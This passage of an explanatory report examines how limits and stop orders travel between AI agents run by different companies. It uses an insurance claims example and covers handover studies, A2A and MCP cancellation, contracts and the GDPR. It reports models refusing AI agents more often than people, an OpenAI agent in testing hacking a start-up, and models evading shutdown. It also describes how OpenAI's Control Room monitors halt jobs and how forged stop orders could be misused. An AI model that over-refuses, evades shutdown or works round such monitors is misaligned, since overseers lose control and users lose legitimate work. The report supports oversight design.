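Neither company's ranking includes other providers. GPT takes instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and Claude takes them from Anthropic, operators and users. Provider B's model can therefore treat provider A's review rule only as something the insurer wants. This makes some sense, because the insurer agreed to provider A's policy, but it also places the rule below anything company B has written in its own instructions.

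Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Handing a forbidden task to a more permissive model would presumably count as a workaround. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

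### "A human must review any denial"

Suppose the claims agent ends its message to company B with that sentence, and company B's agent runs on GPT.

If company B's software presents the message as coming from a user, the sentence counts as an instruction. Company B's agent drafts the refusal, replies that the letter is ready and asks who will review it. The claims agent passes the draft to a claims handler, who notices that the plumber's report contradicts the photographs and asks for another review. Company B's agent then revises the assessment. But if company B's developers have told the agent to send every letter within an hour, their instruction outranks the insurer's, and GPT should send the letter on time.

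If the software presents the message as a tool result, the sentence is only information. GPT might still take it into account, because OpenAI asks it to consider what the people involved plausibly want. Company B's agent might ask company B whether to hold the letter. It might equally send the refusal and reply that the insurer may wish to review it, which would be too late to hold the letter.

The sentence containing the rule can also get lost within Company B, which might use one agent to summarise incoming files and another to write letters. If the summary covers the leak, the bills and the policy terms but omits the last line of the message, the agent that writes the letter never sees the rule. It replies that the task is complete, and the claims agent has no particular reason to ask about a review.

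Even the best of these outcomes may not satisfy provider A if its rule, like Anthropic's, covers the reviewer's qualifications and partial payments. "A human" could be a temporary worker at company B who clicks through drafts, and "any denial" might not cover paying half the claim. Company B's model can't infer those details from the sentence, and OpenAI's 2025 rules give it little reason to try. Under those rules, GPT should not refuse a request unless the chain of command requires it, and should not appoint itself an enforcer of laws or morality.

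### Do written limits survive several handovers?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested what happens to an approval requirement when one agent describes it to the next. In one of their invented office tasks, a company wants to send a summary to an outsider before a deadline, but its security team hasn't approved it. In one call, a model reads the full record and identifies the missing approval. The researchers then have a model write a handover note, and in a separate call, a model chooses an action based on the note without seeing the full policy.

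The experiment covered 1,296 runs with six model configurations. In every run the first stage correctly identified the problem, so the team could trace later failures to the handover note or to how the last agent used it. They counted a requirement as weakened if the note omitted important parts of it or reduced it to a caution.

| How the note treated the requirement | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
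|---|---|---|
| Passed it on in full | 0% | 0% |
| Shortened it but kept a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Left the approval for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Compressed it over several simulated handovers | 97.2% | 31.9% |

The requirement was often still mentioned but no longer presented as binding. In the example with the summary, the note still mentioned the approval but called it a formality to complete afterwards, and the last agent asked to send the document. A search for the word "approval" would have missed the problem.

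A requirement can also be weakened without being broken. Repeated compression damaged almost every requirement, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to nearly twice as many forbidden actions. An agent may read a vague duty to sort out the approval later as permission to carry on now.

The experiment helps show how rules fail, but these percentages don't measure how often rules disappear in ordinary work. The team deliberately put the requirements under pressure, for example by putting a deadline first, and told the last agent not to treat cautions as obstacles. They also simulated the longer chains within a single response, and none of the handovers were between different providers.

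Small losses could still add up over several handovers. In a separate comparison of summaries, a light summary weakened the requirement in 25% of 48 runs without causing any forbidden actions. If each handover independently had a 75% chance of keeping a rule intact, the rule would have a 56% chance of surviving two handovers and a 24% chance of surviving five. Real handovers are unlikely to be independent, since a rule that one agent has softened is probably easier for the next to drop. Copying the original wording at every handover avoids the problem, but each company's software has to do it.

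### How to write a limit that lasts

Sun and colleagues also repaired 64 of their handover notes, most of which had weakened the requirement, by adding back four pieces of information: that the work must stop, what is missing, who can provide it, and what to do in the meantime. The repairs reduced the share of runs in which the last agent chose a forbidden action from 85.2% to zero, and raised the share in which it recognised the obstacle from 6.2% to 99.2%.

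Of the four pieces, the explicit stop had the largest effect. Forbidden actions occurred at a rate of 7.0% when only the stop was removed, and at zero when any one of the other pieces was removed instead. In a related test on new notes, adding only the stop reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to zero, while adding only the missing condition reduced them to 73.4%.

The claims agent could apply this by replacing "A human must review any denial" with "Do not send a full or partial refusal until a qualified claims handler at the insurer has approved the letter. Until then, return it as a draft." This version would also be harder to mistake for general advice about good practice.

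Company B can add its own protection. When the team told the last agent to check for visible authorisation before acting, forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, even though the notes were no better. A stricter instruction reduced them to zero. But the check helps only the agent that has it. If that agent forwards the same note to a third company, the agent there still receives a weakened version of the requirement.

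Some limits are hard to pass on because no agent has written them down yet. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) compares one agent that plays eight lives and remembers them all with a chain of eight agents that play one life each and inherit only a 300-character note. The chain lost rules that take several lives to notice. Neither larger models nor instructions about what to write solved the problem, but giving every new agent the complete record did. Similarly, an insurer's agent might learn over many claims that one firm's repair bills need a second look, but leave this out of a short message to company B. Sending the full history would help, but it would also reveal a lot about other customers to company B.

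A model's compliance may also depend on whether a rule forbids an action or requires one. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) compares the two kinds of rule as a conversation gets longer. With the model Qwen 3.5 397B, compliance with one prohibition fell from 60% at turn 5 to 10% at turn 25, while two of the three positive instructions held at 100%. But the other four prohibitions stayed at 90% or above, and the third positive instruction never rose above 47%. A cautious developer might therefore include both the prohibition and the positive duty to return the letter as a draft, and repeat them just before the agent acts.

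### Do models respond differently to agents and people?

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half from US developers and half from Chinese ones, on matched requests from people and from AI agents. The team took 504 requests that would shift power between the requester and someone else, such as a request for help taking over a rival's position, and 192 control requests that models often refuse for other reasons. They rewrote each so that the requester said it was an AI agent, changing as little else as possible.

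The models refused agents more often than people. For requests that shift power, the odds of refusal were 2.01 to 2.24 times as high for an agent as for a person, depending on the type of request. For the control requests, they were 1.43 times as high. If a model refuses 20% of requests from people, doubling the odds would raise its refusal rate to about 33% for agents, and multiplying them by 1.43 would raise it to about 26%.

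When a model's answer to a power-shifting request depended on who was asking, 71% to 76% of the changes were towards refusing the agent. The gap was larger for requests to take power from an individual than from a whole society, because models were already much more likely to refuse the second kind of request from anyone. More capable models also showed a larger gap, but the team found no such difference between US and Chinese models.

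Each model answered a single message with its reasoning switched off, so an agent that works through a task over many steps might behave differently. The study also measured only refusals, so it does not show whether a model gives less weight to a limit because an agent wrote it. For routine work such as reading repair bills, extra caution about agents would probably make little difference.

Company B's model may not detect that a request comes from an agent, since an A2A message has the same role whether a person or a model wrote it. Martorell and colleagues point out that their result could give agents an incentive to pose as people. They also cite *The interlocutor effect* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), whose title states that models leak more personal data to agents than to humans.

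### Should the insurer rely on trained behaviour?

Company B's model applies its training to every request without needing a protocol, even if the claims agent wrote no limits or the two companies haven't installed the same extension. The model can also respond to a request's meaning, which a permission token can't. A well-trained subagent may therefore recognise that a task is dangerous even if the delegating agent doesn't mention it.

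Trained behaviour helps much less with a condition that only one provider imposes, because provider B had no reason to train its model to follow provider A's review rule. That behaviour can also change whenever company B switches models, without anyone at the insurer noticing.

Published specifications make the behaviour easier to predict, but they describe how developers want their models to behave. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec. In March, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) announced a set of OpenAI tests that measure how closely its models follow the Spec. Such tests can reveal a general weakness, but the insurer can't learn from them where company B's software puts its messages or what the developers' own instructions contain. From outside,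 the insurer can only send test claims and watch what happens.

The insurer could reasonably rely on provider B's training to stop company B's agent from helping with an obvious fraud. For the review rule, the insurer would do better to write out the limit in full, ask company B to confirm that company B's instructions don't override it, and keep for itself the power to send refusal letters.

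## Can a stop order reach a subagent run by another company?

Controlling the mail server lets the insurer hold back a bad letter, but doesn't stop company B's agent from working on a file it should never have received. Suppose the claims agent sends the wrong customer's file at 10:00, a claims handler notices three minutes later, and company B's software does not forward cancellations.

| Time | Event | Still working on the file |
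|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The claims agent sends the file, and company B's agent opens a task | Claims agent, company B's agent |
| 10:02 | Company B's agent calls the photograph tool, which opens a task of its own and sends the photographs to provider C | Claims agent, company B's agent, the tool, provider C's model |
| 10:03 | The insurer halts the claims agent | Company B's agent, the tool, provider C's model |
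| 10:05 | The insurer asks company B's agent to cancel its task, and it does | The tool, provider C's model |
| 10:06 | Provider C's model finishes, and the tool stores its assessment | Nobody, but four other companies may hold copies |

Halting the claims agent does not stop company B's agent. Under A2A, a task does not depend on the client staying connected, so company B's agent keeps working after the claims agent disconnects. The halt can even leave the insurer unable to cancel the task, because the claims agent may be the only program at the insurer that has the task's identifier. The insurer needs a separate program that records every task its agents open and can cancel those tasks after the agents have stopped.

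The insurer may receive the task's identifier too late to cancel the task. Ghumare warns that A2A's call for sending a message blocks by default, so it returns only when the task has ended or paused. To get the identifier sooner, the insurer can ask for an immediate reply or follow the task through a stream, which begins with the task's details. Otherwise, it can ask company B's agent to list the insurer's tasks that are still in progress and look for the right one.

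### What CancelTask asks of company B

A2A's `CancelTask` request contains one task identifier and, optionally, metadata. Company B's agent tries to cancel the task and returns its updated state, but A2A does not guarantee success. The agent may not support cancellation at the task's current stage. If the task has already completed, failed, or been rejected or cancelled, the agent returns `TaskNotCancelableError`.

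The insurer can safely repeat the request if no reply arrives, because a second cancellation has no further effect. It may get a "not found" error the second time, which can mean company B has already cancelled the task and deleted its record. The request covers only one task, so if the claims agent split the file into five tasks, the insurer has to cancel each one separately.

A status of "cancelled" is company B's own report about machines the insurer can't inspect. Google Cloud's *Method* gives even less assurance about its cancel method, stating only that if the agent supports cancellation, the client should expect no more updates on the task. But updates can also end because the connection dropped or because the agent gave up sending notifications after several failed deliveries, as A2A allows. The insurer would learn more from its own logs, which show whether company B's agent is still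 trying to open claim files.

Cancelling a task also doesn't delete any data. `CancelTask` has no field for asking company B to erase the file, which is probably what the customer would care about most.

### Cancelling the photograph tool

Company B's agent called the photograph tool over MCP, which handles long-running work through an official extension. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) lets the tool's server decide for each call whether to answer directly or open a task. If the server opens a task, company B's application can later send `tasks/cancel` with the task's identifier.

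The server must check that the caller is allowed to access the task and must acknowledge a valid request with an empty result. It should return an error if it doesn't recognise the identifier. But the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement, and may end as "completed" if the work finishes first.

This extension replaced an experimental tasks feature that returned the task's state in reply to a cancellation. Chang and McCaffrey dropped the state from the reply because a separate process often decides whether and when to stop, so the state would usually have given the client no new information. The empty reply is less misleading, but company B has to ask for the status again to find out what happened. The extension lets it skip that step and delete its own records as soon as it has sent the cancellation, but then it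 may never find out whether the tool stopped. MCP also has no way to list tasks, so company B can't look up an identifier that it has lost.

An MCP task has a time-to-live, which the server sets and may change. Once that time has passed, the server may mark the task as failed and delete its record, but the extension doesn't require the server to stop the work.

Other systems have stricter rules than MCP. The Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to programming agents, makes support for cancellation optional, but software that supports it must cancel the activity when asked. According to the protocol's text, some programs can do little about a cancellation, for example because they handle only one thing at a time. *CancelTask*, from the defence technology company Anduril, cancels a task immediately if no agent has received it yet. Once an agent has received the task, it decides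 whether cancellation is possible, and must report either that it has ended the task or why it can't. If MCP had a similar reporting rule, the tool could still carry on, but company B would at least know that it had.

### Does company B have to pass the order on?

Neither protocol requires an agent to forward a cancellation to its own subagents. A2A's definition of `CancelTask` covers only the specified task. MCP's extension does not require a server to cancel work it has started elsewhere. Ghumare notes that A2A does not describe what an agent calls inside its own process, so a rule requiring the agent to cancel those calls would have to refer to work the protocol deliberately leaves out.

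Company B may still forward the order out of self-interest. If the tool charges by the minute, company B saves money by cancelling, and the tool's operator saves money by cancelling its call to provider C. They have no such incentive if they have already paid for the whole job.

Automatic forwarding can also do damage. Company B might have sent photographs from 20 claims in a single tool call, so cancelling the call to stop one claim would lose the work on the other 19. An agent that has paid a repair firm but not yet recorded the payment should probably record it before stopping. A sensible rule would let agents complete or undo a step like this but not start anything new.

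Each company in the chain adds a chance of failure and a possible delay. Suppose company B, the tool's operator and provider C each have an independent 90% chance of acting on a cancellation they receive, and that a company that fails to act doesn't forward it. The order then takes effect at all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). If each company spends 30 seconds stopping its own work before forwarding the order, provider C stops after 90 seconds. If each forwards the order first, provider C can stop after little more than 30 seconds.

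### Taking away access

Besides relying on cooperation, the insurer can take away things the subagents need. The delays in the table are rough guesses.

| Step | Who can take it | Likely delay | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let credentials expire | Whoever issued them | Up to the credential's full lifetime | Work on data that the agent has already copied |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds if servers check with the issuer at every use, otherwise until expiry | Work on data that the agent has already copied |
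| Block company B from the insurer's network | The insurer | Seconds or minutes | Traffic between company B and other companies |
| Suspend company B's account with provider B | Provider B | Hours or days | Work on another provider's model or on company B's own machines |

The insurer should send `CancelTask` before it disables the account that the claims agent uses at company B. An A2A agent must refuse requests with invalid credentials, including expired ones, so once that account is disabled, company B's agent will refuse the cancellation too. The insurer can immediately revoke the separate credentials that company B's agent uses to open the insurer's files.

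Revoking a credential may not stop all data flows. Lotfi and colleagues' work on A2A's weaknesses describes data that agents send after revocation. If the claims agent registered a web address for updates, A2A keeps that registration until the task ends or the client deletes it. The insurer should also delete the registration while it still has a valid login.

Provider B could stop its model by suspending company B's account, but the insurer is not provider B's customer. Provider B would have to check the complaint first, and a suspension would interrupt company B's work for all its other clients. The suspension also wouldn't affect provider C, whose customer is the tool's operator. The insurer may not know that provider C is involved.

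Short-lived credentials are more dependable because they expire even if nobody passes on the order. Suppose three are in use when the insurer stops the job. Company B's agent has a 15-minute token for the insurer's claim files. The photograph tool has a one-hour token for company B's image store, and provider C has an eight-hour link to the tool operator's storage. If nobody issues new credentials after the stop, the worst case is that each company issued its credential just beforehand. Access can then outlast the stop order by at most

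max(15 minutes, 1 hour, 8 hours) = 8 hours.

Shortening the insurer's token to one minute wouldn't change this limit. Replacing the eight-hour link with a 30-minute one would reduce it to an hour.

The calculation assumes that every issuer is told about the stop. If company B and the tool's operator aren't, the lifetimes can add up. Company B might issue the tool's token just before the insurer's token expires, and the tool's operator might issue provider C's link just before the tool's token expires. Access could then last 9 hours and 15 minutes. Signed delegation tokens can prevent this if no later permission can outlast the original one. All access derived from the insurer's token then ends within 15 minutes. An API key without an expiry date works until someone revokes it.

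None of these figures limits how long company B's agent can keep running. The agent received the claim file at 10:00 and can keep reading its copy after every credential has expired. If company B runs an open model on its own servers, it also doesn't need a provider's permission to continue. It could finish the refusal the next day and send it from its own mail server.

### How one company can stop within 35 seconds

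Inside a single company, a stop order can take effect much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room*, from November 2026, describes a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job.

According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's report, *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in a research job. If they find a serious enough problem, the monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model finds that the job no longer has permission and refuses the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds, which OpenAI is trying to shorten, comes from a cache in the permission check. Companies that accept each other's tokens face a similar trade-off, because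 a server that stores the result of an earlier check takes longer to detect a revocation.

Control Room is also fail-closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software rejects all affected requests until the service returns, so an agent that disables Control Room stops its own work.

This design suits agents because an agent needs new model output for almost every step. OpenAI runs the models, assigns the job identifiers and decides who may stop a job. In the insurance example, providers B and C run their models separately, and each hop has a different task identifier. Even if provider B had a similar system, the insurer couldn't tell it which job to stop without help from company B. The tracing labels that MCP standardised in July might serve as a shared identifier, but only if every company kept them and let outsiders use them in stop requests.

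The 35-second figure covers only model output, so a script that an agent has already started might keep running. 凤凰网 reports that the system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs and that OpenAI is extending it to other research, while models that serve outside customers have separate arrangements for taking them offline. If company B's agent runs on GPT, the insurer can't assume that a request to OpenAI would stop it within 35 seconds.

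Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires the company's models to accept shutdown, which would matter if a model tried to resist or evade an order. In the timeline, the model at provider C never receives an order, so whether it would obey makes no difference. Company B's software handles `CancelTask` and can end the job without involving the model.

### A stop signal between companies

Companies can already tell each other when they withdraw access. For example, the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets one company notify another that it has ended a user's session, and the receiving company decides how to respond. Company B and the tool's operator could receive a similar notice to stop renewing credentials for a claim, so the credentials' lifetimes would no longer add up.

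A2A could also carry a fuller stop order through an extension. The metadata in `CancelTask` could include the original job's identity, an instruction for each agent to forward the order, and a request for a list of the subagents that confirmed. If a confirmation was missing, the insurer would know whom to telephone. Google Cloud's version of the method requires an empty request body, so the order would have to go elsewhere, such as in a header.

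Under a stricter design, company B's agent would need a fresh signed permission from the insurer every five minutes and would pause if none arrived. This copies the fail-closed principle of Control Room and doesn't depend on each company forwarding an order. The insurer would still have to trust company B to obey the rule on its own machines. An outage at the insurer would also halt work at every partner, and an attacker could cause one. A false stop would mostly just delay a research job, but it could be much more serious for a hospital's agents.

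Governments might also send stop orders. In July 2026, after an OpenAI agent in testing hacked a technology start-up, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to be able to stop their models from running, cut off users, and suspend an account or pattern of use that poses certain risks. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take such steps.

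The company would have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would check through an audit, inspection or other review. The company would also have to notify operators and users as far as practicable, so company B might hear that its model was about to stop. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Neither A2A nor MCP has a comparable check that a cancellation worked.

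The bill would do little for the insurer, though. A misdirected claim file would not trigger the bill's emergency powers, which cover incidents such as a model evading a shutdown or causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Each company's duties cover only its own technology, so an order to provider B would not stop provider C's model. The duties also apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue from the technology, which probably excludes company B and the tool's operator.

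### Who could misuse a stop signal?

Attackers could misuse a signal that reliably stops work. A fraudster could halt the agent that checks for suspicious claims, or a competitor could freeze an insurer's whole claims department. A false instruction that restricts an agent usually does less harm than one that grants it permission, but a stop order is the most extreme restriction, and a false one does more harm the more tasks it covers.

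Forgery is a smaller problem when each company passes the stop order only to the next one. Company B opened the task at the photograph tool, so it may cancel that task whatever the insurer wants. The tool's operator only has to check that the request comes from company B. MCP already requires this check, along with task identifiers that outsiders can't guess. However, the order won't reach the remaining agents if one company neglects to pass it on.

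The insurer could avoid this weakness by sending the stop order straight to the tool's operator, but the operator would need stronger proof. It has never dealt with the insurer, so it would have to verify that the insurer both started the job and sent the order. Signed delegation chains could prove this, but they aren't yet in general use. Anyone who stole the insurer's signing key could also stop every job the insurer had started.

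Someone with genuine authority can misuse it too. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the appeals court treated a supplier's ability to deny use of its product as a security risk. A provider that could stop work throughout a delegation chain would have more of this power. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports similar concerns about government orders, which could disrupt businesses that depend on the models. The bill requires the Secretary, when setting the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving users to a backup. A company could ask for an order to be reconsidered within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime.

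Companies could limit the harm from forged stop orders by requiring stronger proof for broader or longer ones. Company B might pause a single claim for ten minutes on any request from the insurer's usual account, but require a named manager's signature before cancelling the claim or pausing the insurer's other work. Without the signature, a forged request could only delay one claim by ten minutes. A claims handler who noticed the wrong file at 10:03 could still pause the claim before finding the manager.

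## What do contracts and laws require to be passed on?

A2A and MCP let company B ignore a review rule or a stop order, though a contract or a law could require it to comply. Provider A's usage policy doesn't bind company B, so if company B sends an unreviewed refusal, provider A can normally complain only to the insurer. Provider A might have a claim against company B if company B knew about the rule and persuaded the insurer to break it, but company B probably doesn't know about the rule.

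### Whom a usage policy binds

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the usage policy part of the agreement with each business customer. The customer and its users, including the end users of products it builds, may use Claude only within that policy. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account, and Anthropic may suspend the customer for one user's actions. If a user's breach leads a third party to sue Anthropic, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any damages. The usual liability limit of 12 months' fees does not apply to that duty.

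Other providers have similar terms. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from letting their end users break its policies. A newer version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, offers models from several providers through its Bedrock service. The Cohere terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* treat any breach by a user as the customer's own and require the customer to report it immediately.

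All these terms cover the people who send work to a model, but not the companies to which an agent running on that model sends work. If company B's agent runs on GPT, the insurer is company B's end user, and company B has to make sure the insurer follows OpenAI's policies.

| Party | Policy it accepted itself | Policy that reaches it as a user |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Provider A's | Provider B's, through company B |
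| Company B | Provider B's | Provider C's, through the tool's operator |
| The tool's operator | Provider C's | None |

If all three providers use terms like these, the insurer and company B must each follow two policies, while the tool's operator, at the end of the chain, must follow only one.

Providers mostly let customers decide how to control their users. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require companies on its Team and Enterprise plans to tell their users that the usage policy applies. A company that builds on the API is responsible for its users, but the general terms don't prescribe a contract with those users.

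Some software companies write the provider's terms into their own contracts anyway. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) direct its customers to the terms of AWS and of each model's seller. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements in which the buyer accepts the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms. The insurer could put a similar clause in its contract with company B. But many of provider A's terms make no sense for a company that doesn't use provider A's model, so a short list of conditions would be easier to follow than a clause adopting all of them.

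### Terms about agents and tools

Anthropic's usage policy makes users responsible for what their agents do, including through tools and connected systems. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for the actions the company's agentic features take and the content they share on a customer's behalf. Customers must also provide oversight that suits the task and its possible consequences.

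These clauses probably cover a refusal letter if the claims agent asked company B to write to the customer. The insurer has a better defence if its agent asked for a draft and company B's agent sent the letter anyway. Making company B responsible for the review doesn't release the insurer from its own obligation, because Anthropic doesn't let customers transfer their obligations without its written consent.

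Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a political consultant had an agent on Claude disguise a campaign task so that a subagent on GPT would accept it, the consultant would break Anthropic's policy as well as OpenAI's, even though Anthropic allows honest campaigning. The clause doesn't require other providers to follow Anthropic's policy.

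OpenAI does bind the receiving company when that company connects an app to ChatGPT. Its terms for app developers forbid apps that violate its policies, and developers may not use the requests they receive to develop competing models. If the photograph tool were a ChatGPT app, its operator would have accepted these rules even if the tool used provider C's model. Anthropic similarly requires software listed in its directories to follow a separate directory policy. A tool's operator has a reason to agree because it wants the listing, but Company B can publish an A2A agent on its own website without a listing from any provider.

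Once ChatGPT sends a customer's data to an outside app, the app's own terms govern that data, and OpenAI accepts no further responsibility unless it owns the app. OpenAI tells customers to enable an app only if they trust it and have read its terms and privacy policy. A person can do that before adding one app, but an agent that picks tools during a task may use several whose terms nobody has read.

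### Passing one model's output to another

Customers of Anthropic and OpenAI own the output they get, so the insurer may send text written by Claude to an agent on GPT. The providers' restrictions mainly concern training. If company B only reads the claims agent's message, it is using the text as an input. If it saves thousands of messages and trains its own document model on them, it is doing what Anthropic forbids its own customers to do without permission. Company B never agreed to that restriction, so the insurer needs to ban training in its contract with company B. Anthropic also forbids customers to support someone else's attempt to build a competing model, and an insurer that knew what company B was doing could be breaking that rule.

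Anthropic also requires customers to get approval before reselling access to Claude, though they may build it into products for others. An agent that reads claim files is clearly a product, but an A2A agent that forwards every message to Claude unchanged and returns the answer looks much more like resale. Cohere's terms on Bedrock similarly allow end users to reach its models only through the customer's application.

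The insurer can also lose legal protection by mixing providers. Anthropic promises to defend paying customers if someone claims that Claude's output infringes their copyright or other intellectual property, except to the extent that the claim arises from combining the output with technology Anthropic didn't provide. OpenAI has a similar exception for output that someone has modified or combined with other companies' products. If one provider's model drafts a report and another's rewrites it, the insurer might therefore lack full protection from either provider.

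### Several models on one cloud platform

On Bedrock, the insurer can change models without leaving AWS, but the seller may change too. Anthropic and Cohere sell their own models there, under their own terms. AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models, subject to each model's licence. Switching from Claude to Qwen therefore removes Anthropic's usage policy from the contract.

AWS (2025) applies its responsible AI policy to every model it provides, including those from other companies, and forbids customers to let others use them for banned purposes. Customers who use AI for consequential decisions must assess the risks and arrange appropriate human oversight. The policy's examples of such decisions include lending and government benefits but not insurance claims, although the list is open-ended. Customers and their end users are also responsible for any "failures to take action", which would fit a review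 that never happened. Anthropic says that customers who use Claude through a cloud platform must follow that platform's policies, so the insurer must follow both Anthropic's and AWS's rules.

A common platform is therefore one place where contracts already set a shared minimum. That minimum covers company B only if its model also runs on the platform.

### How data protection duties travel

EU data protection law requires some duties to pass from company to company. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the insurance example, the insurer is the controller and company B is a processor.

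Under Article 28, company B needs the insurer's written authorisation before it brings in another processor. The insurer can approve a particular company or give a general authorisation. With a general authorisation, company B must tell the insurer about each new or replacement processor in advance so that the insurer can object. Company B must also impose the same data protection obligations on the new processor by contract. If that processor fails to meet them, company B remains fully liable to the insurer.

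| Before the data reaches | Authorisation | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Company B | The insurer chooses it | Between the insurer and company B |
| Provider B | The insurer approves it, or doesn't object | Between company B and provider B |
| The tool's operator | The insurer approves it, or doesn't object | Between company B and the tool's operator |
| Provider C | Approval passes down through company B | Between the tool's operator and provider C |

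Suppose company B's agent finds the photograph tool in a public directory and sends it the customer's photographs seconds later. If the insurer hasn't authorised the tool's operator, company B has broken Article 28 of the GDPR, however good the tool is. The fine can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Removing the customer's name, address and claim number first might put the photographs outside the GDPR for the operator, but only if the operator has no reasonable way to identify the customer.

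The insurer must also be able to find out who is in the chain. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, advised in an October 2024 opinion that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available. A2A lets company B hide its suppliers, but company B can't hide from the insurer any supplier that handles this customer's data.

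The stop order, `CancelTask`, has no field for erasing a file, but under Article 28 the contract must require the processor to delete or return personal data when its services end. The contract must also provide for security, confidentiality and audits.

Most of a usage policy falls outside these duties. Provider A's review rule isn't itself a data protection obligation, but the insurer can partly turn it into one, because a processor may use personal data only on the controller's documented instructions. The instructions could let company B use the customer's name and address to prepare a draft but not to send a letter. Sending the refusal would then breach the GDPR, and the instruction would have to bind any processor further down the chain. This works because a refusal letter needs personal data, so it wouldn't help a novelist's agent pass on a ban on erotica.

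Another part of the GDPR, Article 22, directly overlaps with provider A's review rule. It restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If such a decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, the controller must still offer human intervention. The insurer may therefore owe the customer access to a human reviewer, whichever provider's model writes the letter. Provider A requires a human to review the letter before it goes out, but Article 22 doesn't always require this.

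The necessary data processing contracts are already routine. Anthropic includes a data processing addendum in its commercial terms, and OpenAI (2025) includes one in its services agreement. AWS (2026) adds the EU's standard clauses for transfers from one processor to another, which apply when personal data leaves Europe for a country without an approved level of protection. Providers have a strong reason to offer these documents, because European customers couldn't lawfully send them personal data otherwise. No comparable law requires providers to pass on each other's usage policies.

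### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act requires written agreements along the supply chain only for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 25, the provider of such a system must have a written agreement with anyone who supplies an AI system, tool, service or component for it. ("Provider" has a broader meaning in the Act, and includes an insurer that builds a system and puts it into service under its own name.) The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

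The water damage claim doesn't qualify because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but not the handling of home insurance claims. If the insurer used the same agents to price health insurance, it would need agreements with company B and perhaps with the tool's operator. Those agreements would help the insurer obtain technical information, but they wouldn't have to include provider A's usage policy.

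Article 25 also covers changes of purpose. Suppose company B sells its document agent for general office work and the insurer uses it to price health insurance. The insurer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and company B has to cooperate with it unless company B has clearly specified that nobody may turn its agent into a high-risk system. Saying so on an Agent Card might therefore have legal effect, even though A2A has no standard field for it.

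These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as insurance pricing. On that timetable, insurers have another year to arrange the agreements.

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to businesses that build the models into their own AI systems. The documentation must include the acceptable use policies that apply, the tasks the model is meant for and its licence. Providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and most open-source models are exempt. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

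This comes closest to a legal duty to pass on a usage policy, but it covers only one step. Provider A must give its policy to the insurer, and provider B must give its policy to company B, which builds the document agent. The insurer and company B had to accept those policies anyway, and neither has to pass its provider's policy on to the other.

### Official guidance on agents

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It advises organisations to limit what their agents can access and to keep people meaningfully accountable for them. It also advises organisations that buy models, agents or tools from outside to settle in their contracts who is responsible for what. This is sensible advice for the insurer and company B, but they can follow it only if they have a contract before the work starts.

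The UK's Information Commissioner's Office also said in a report the same month that as agents bring more companies into a task, it becomes harder to tell which are controllers and which are processors. Under the GDPR, a processor that starts deciding for itself why and how to use the data counts as a controller for that use. If company B's agent decides to keep the photographs to improve its service, company B takes on a controller's duties, possibly without any employee having made that decision.

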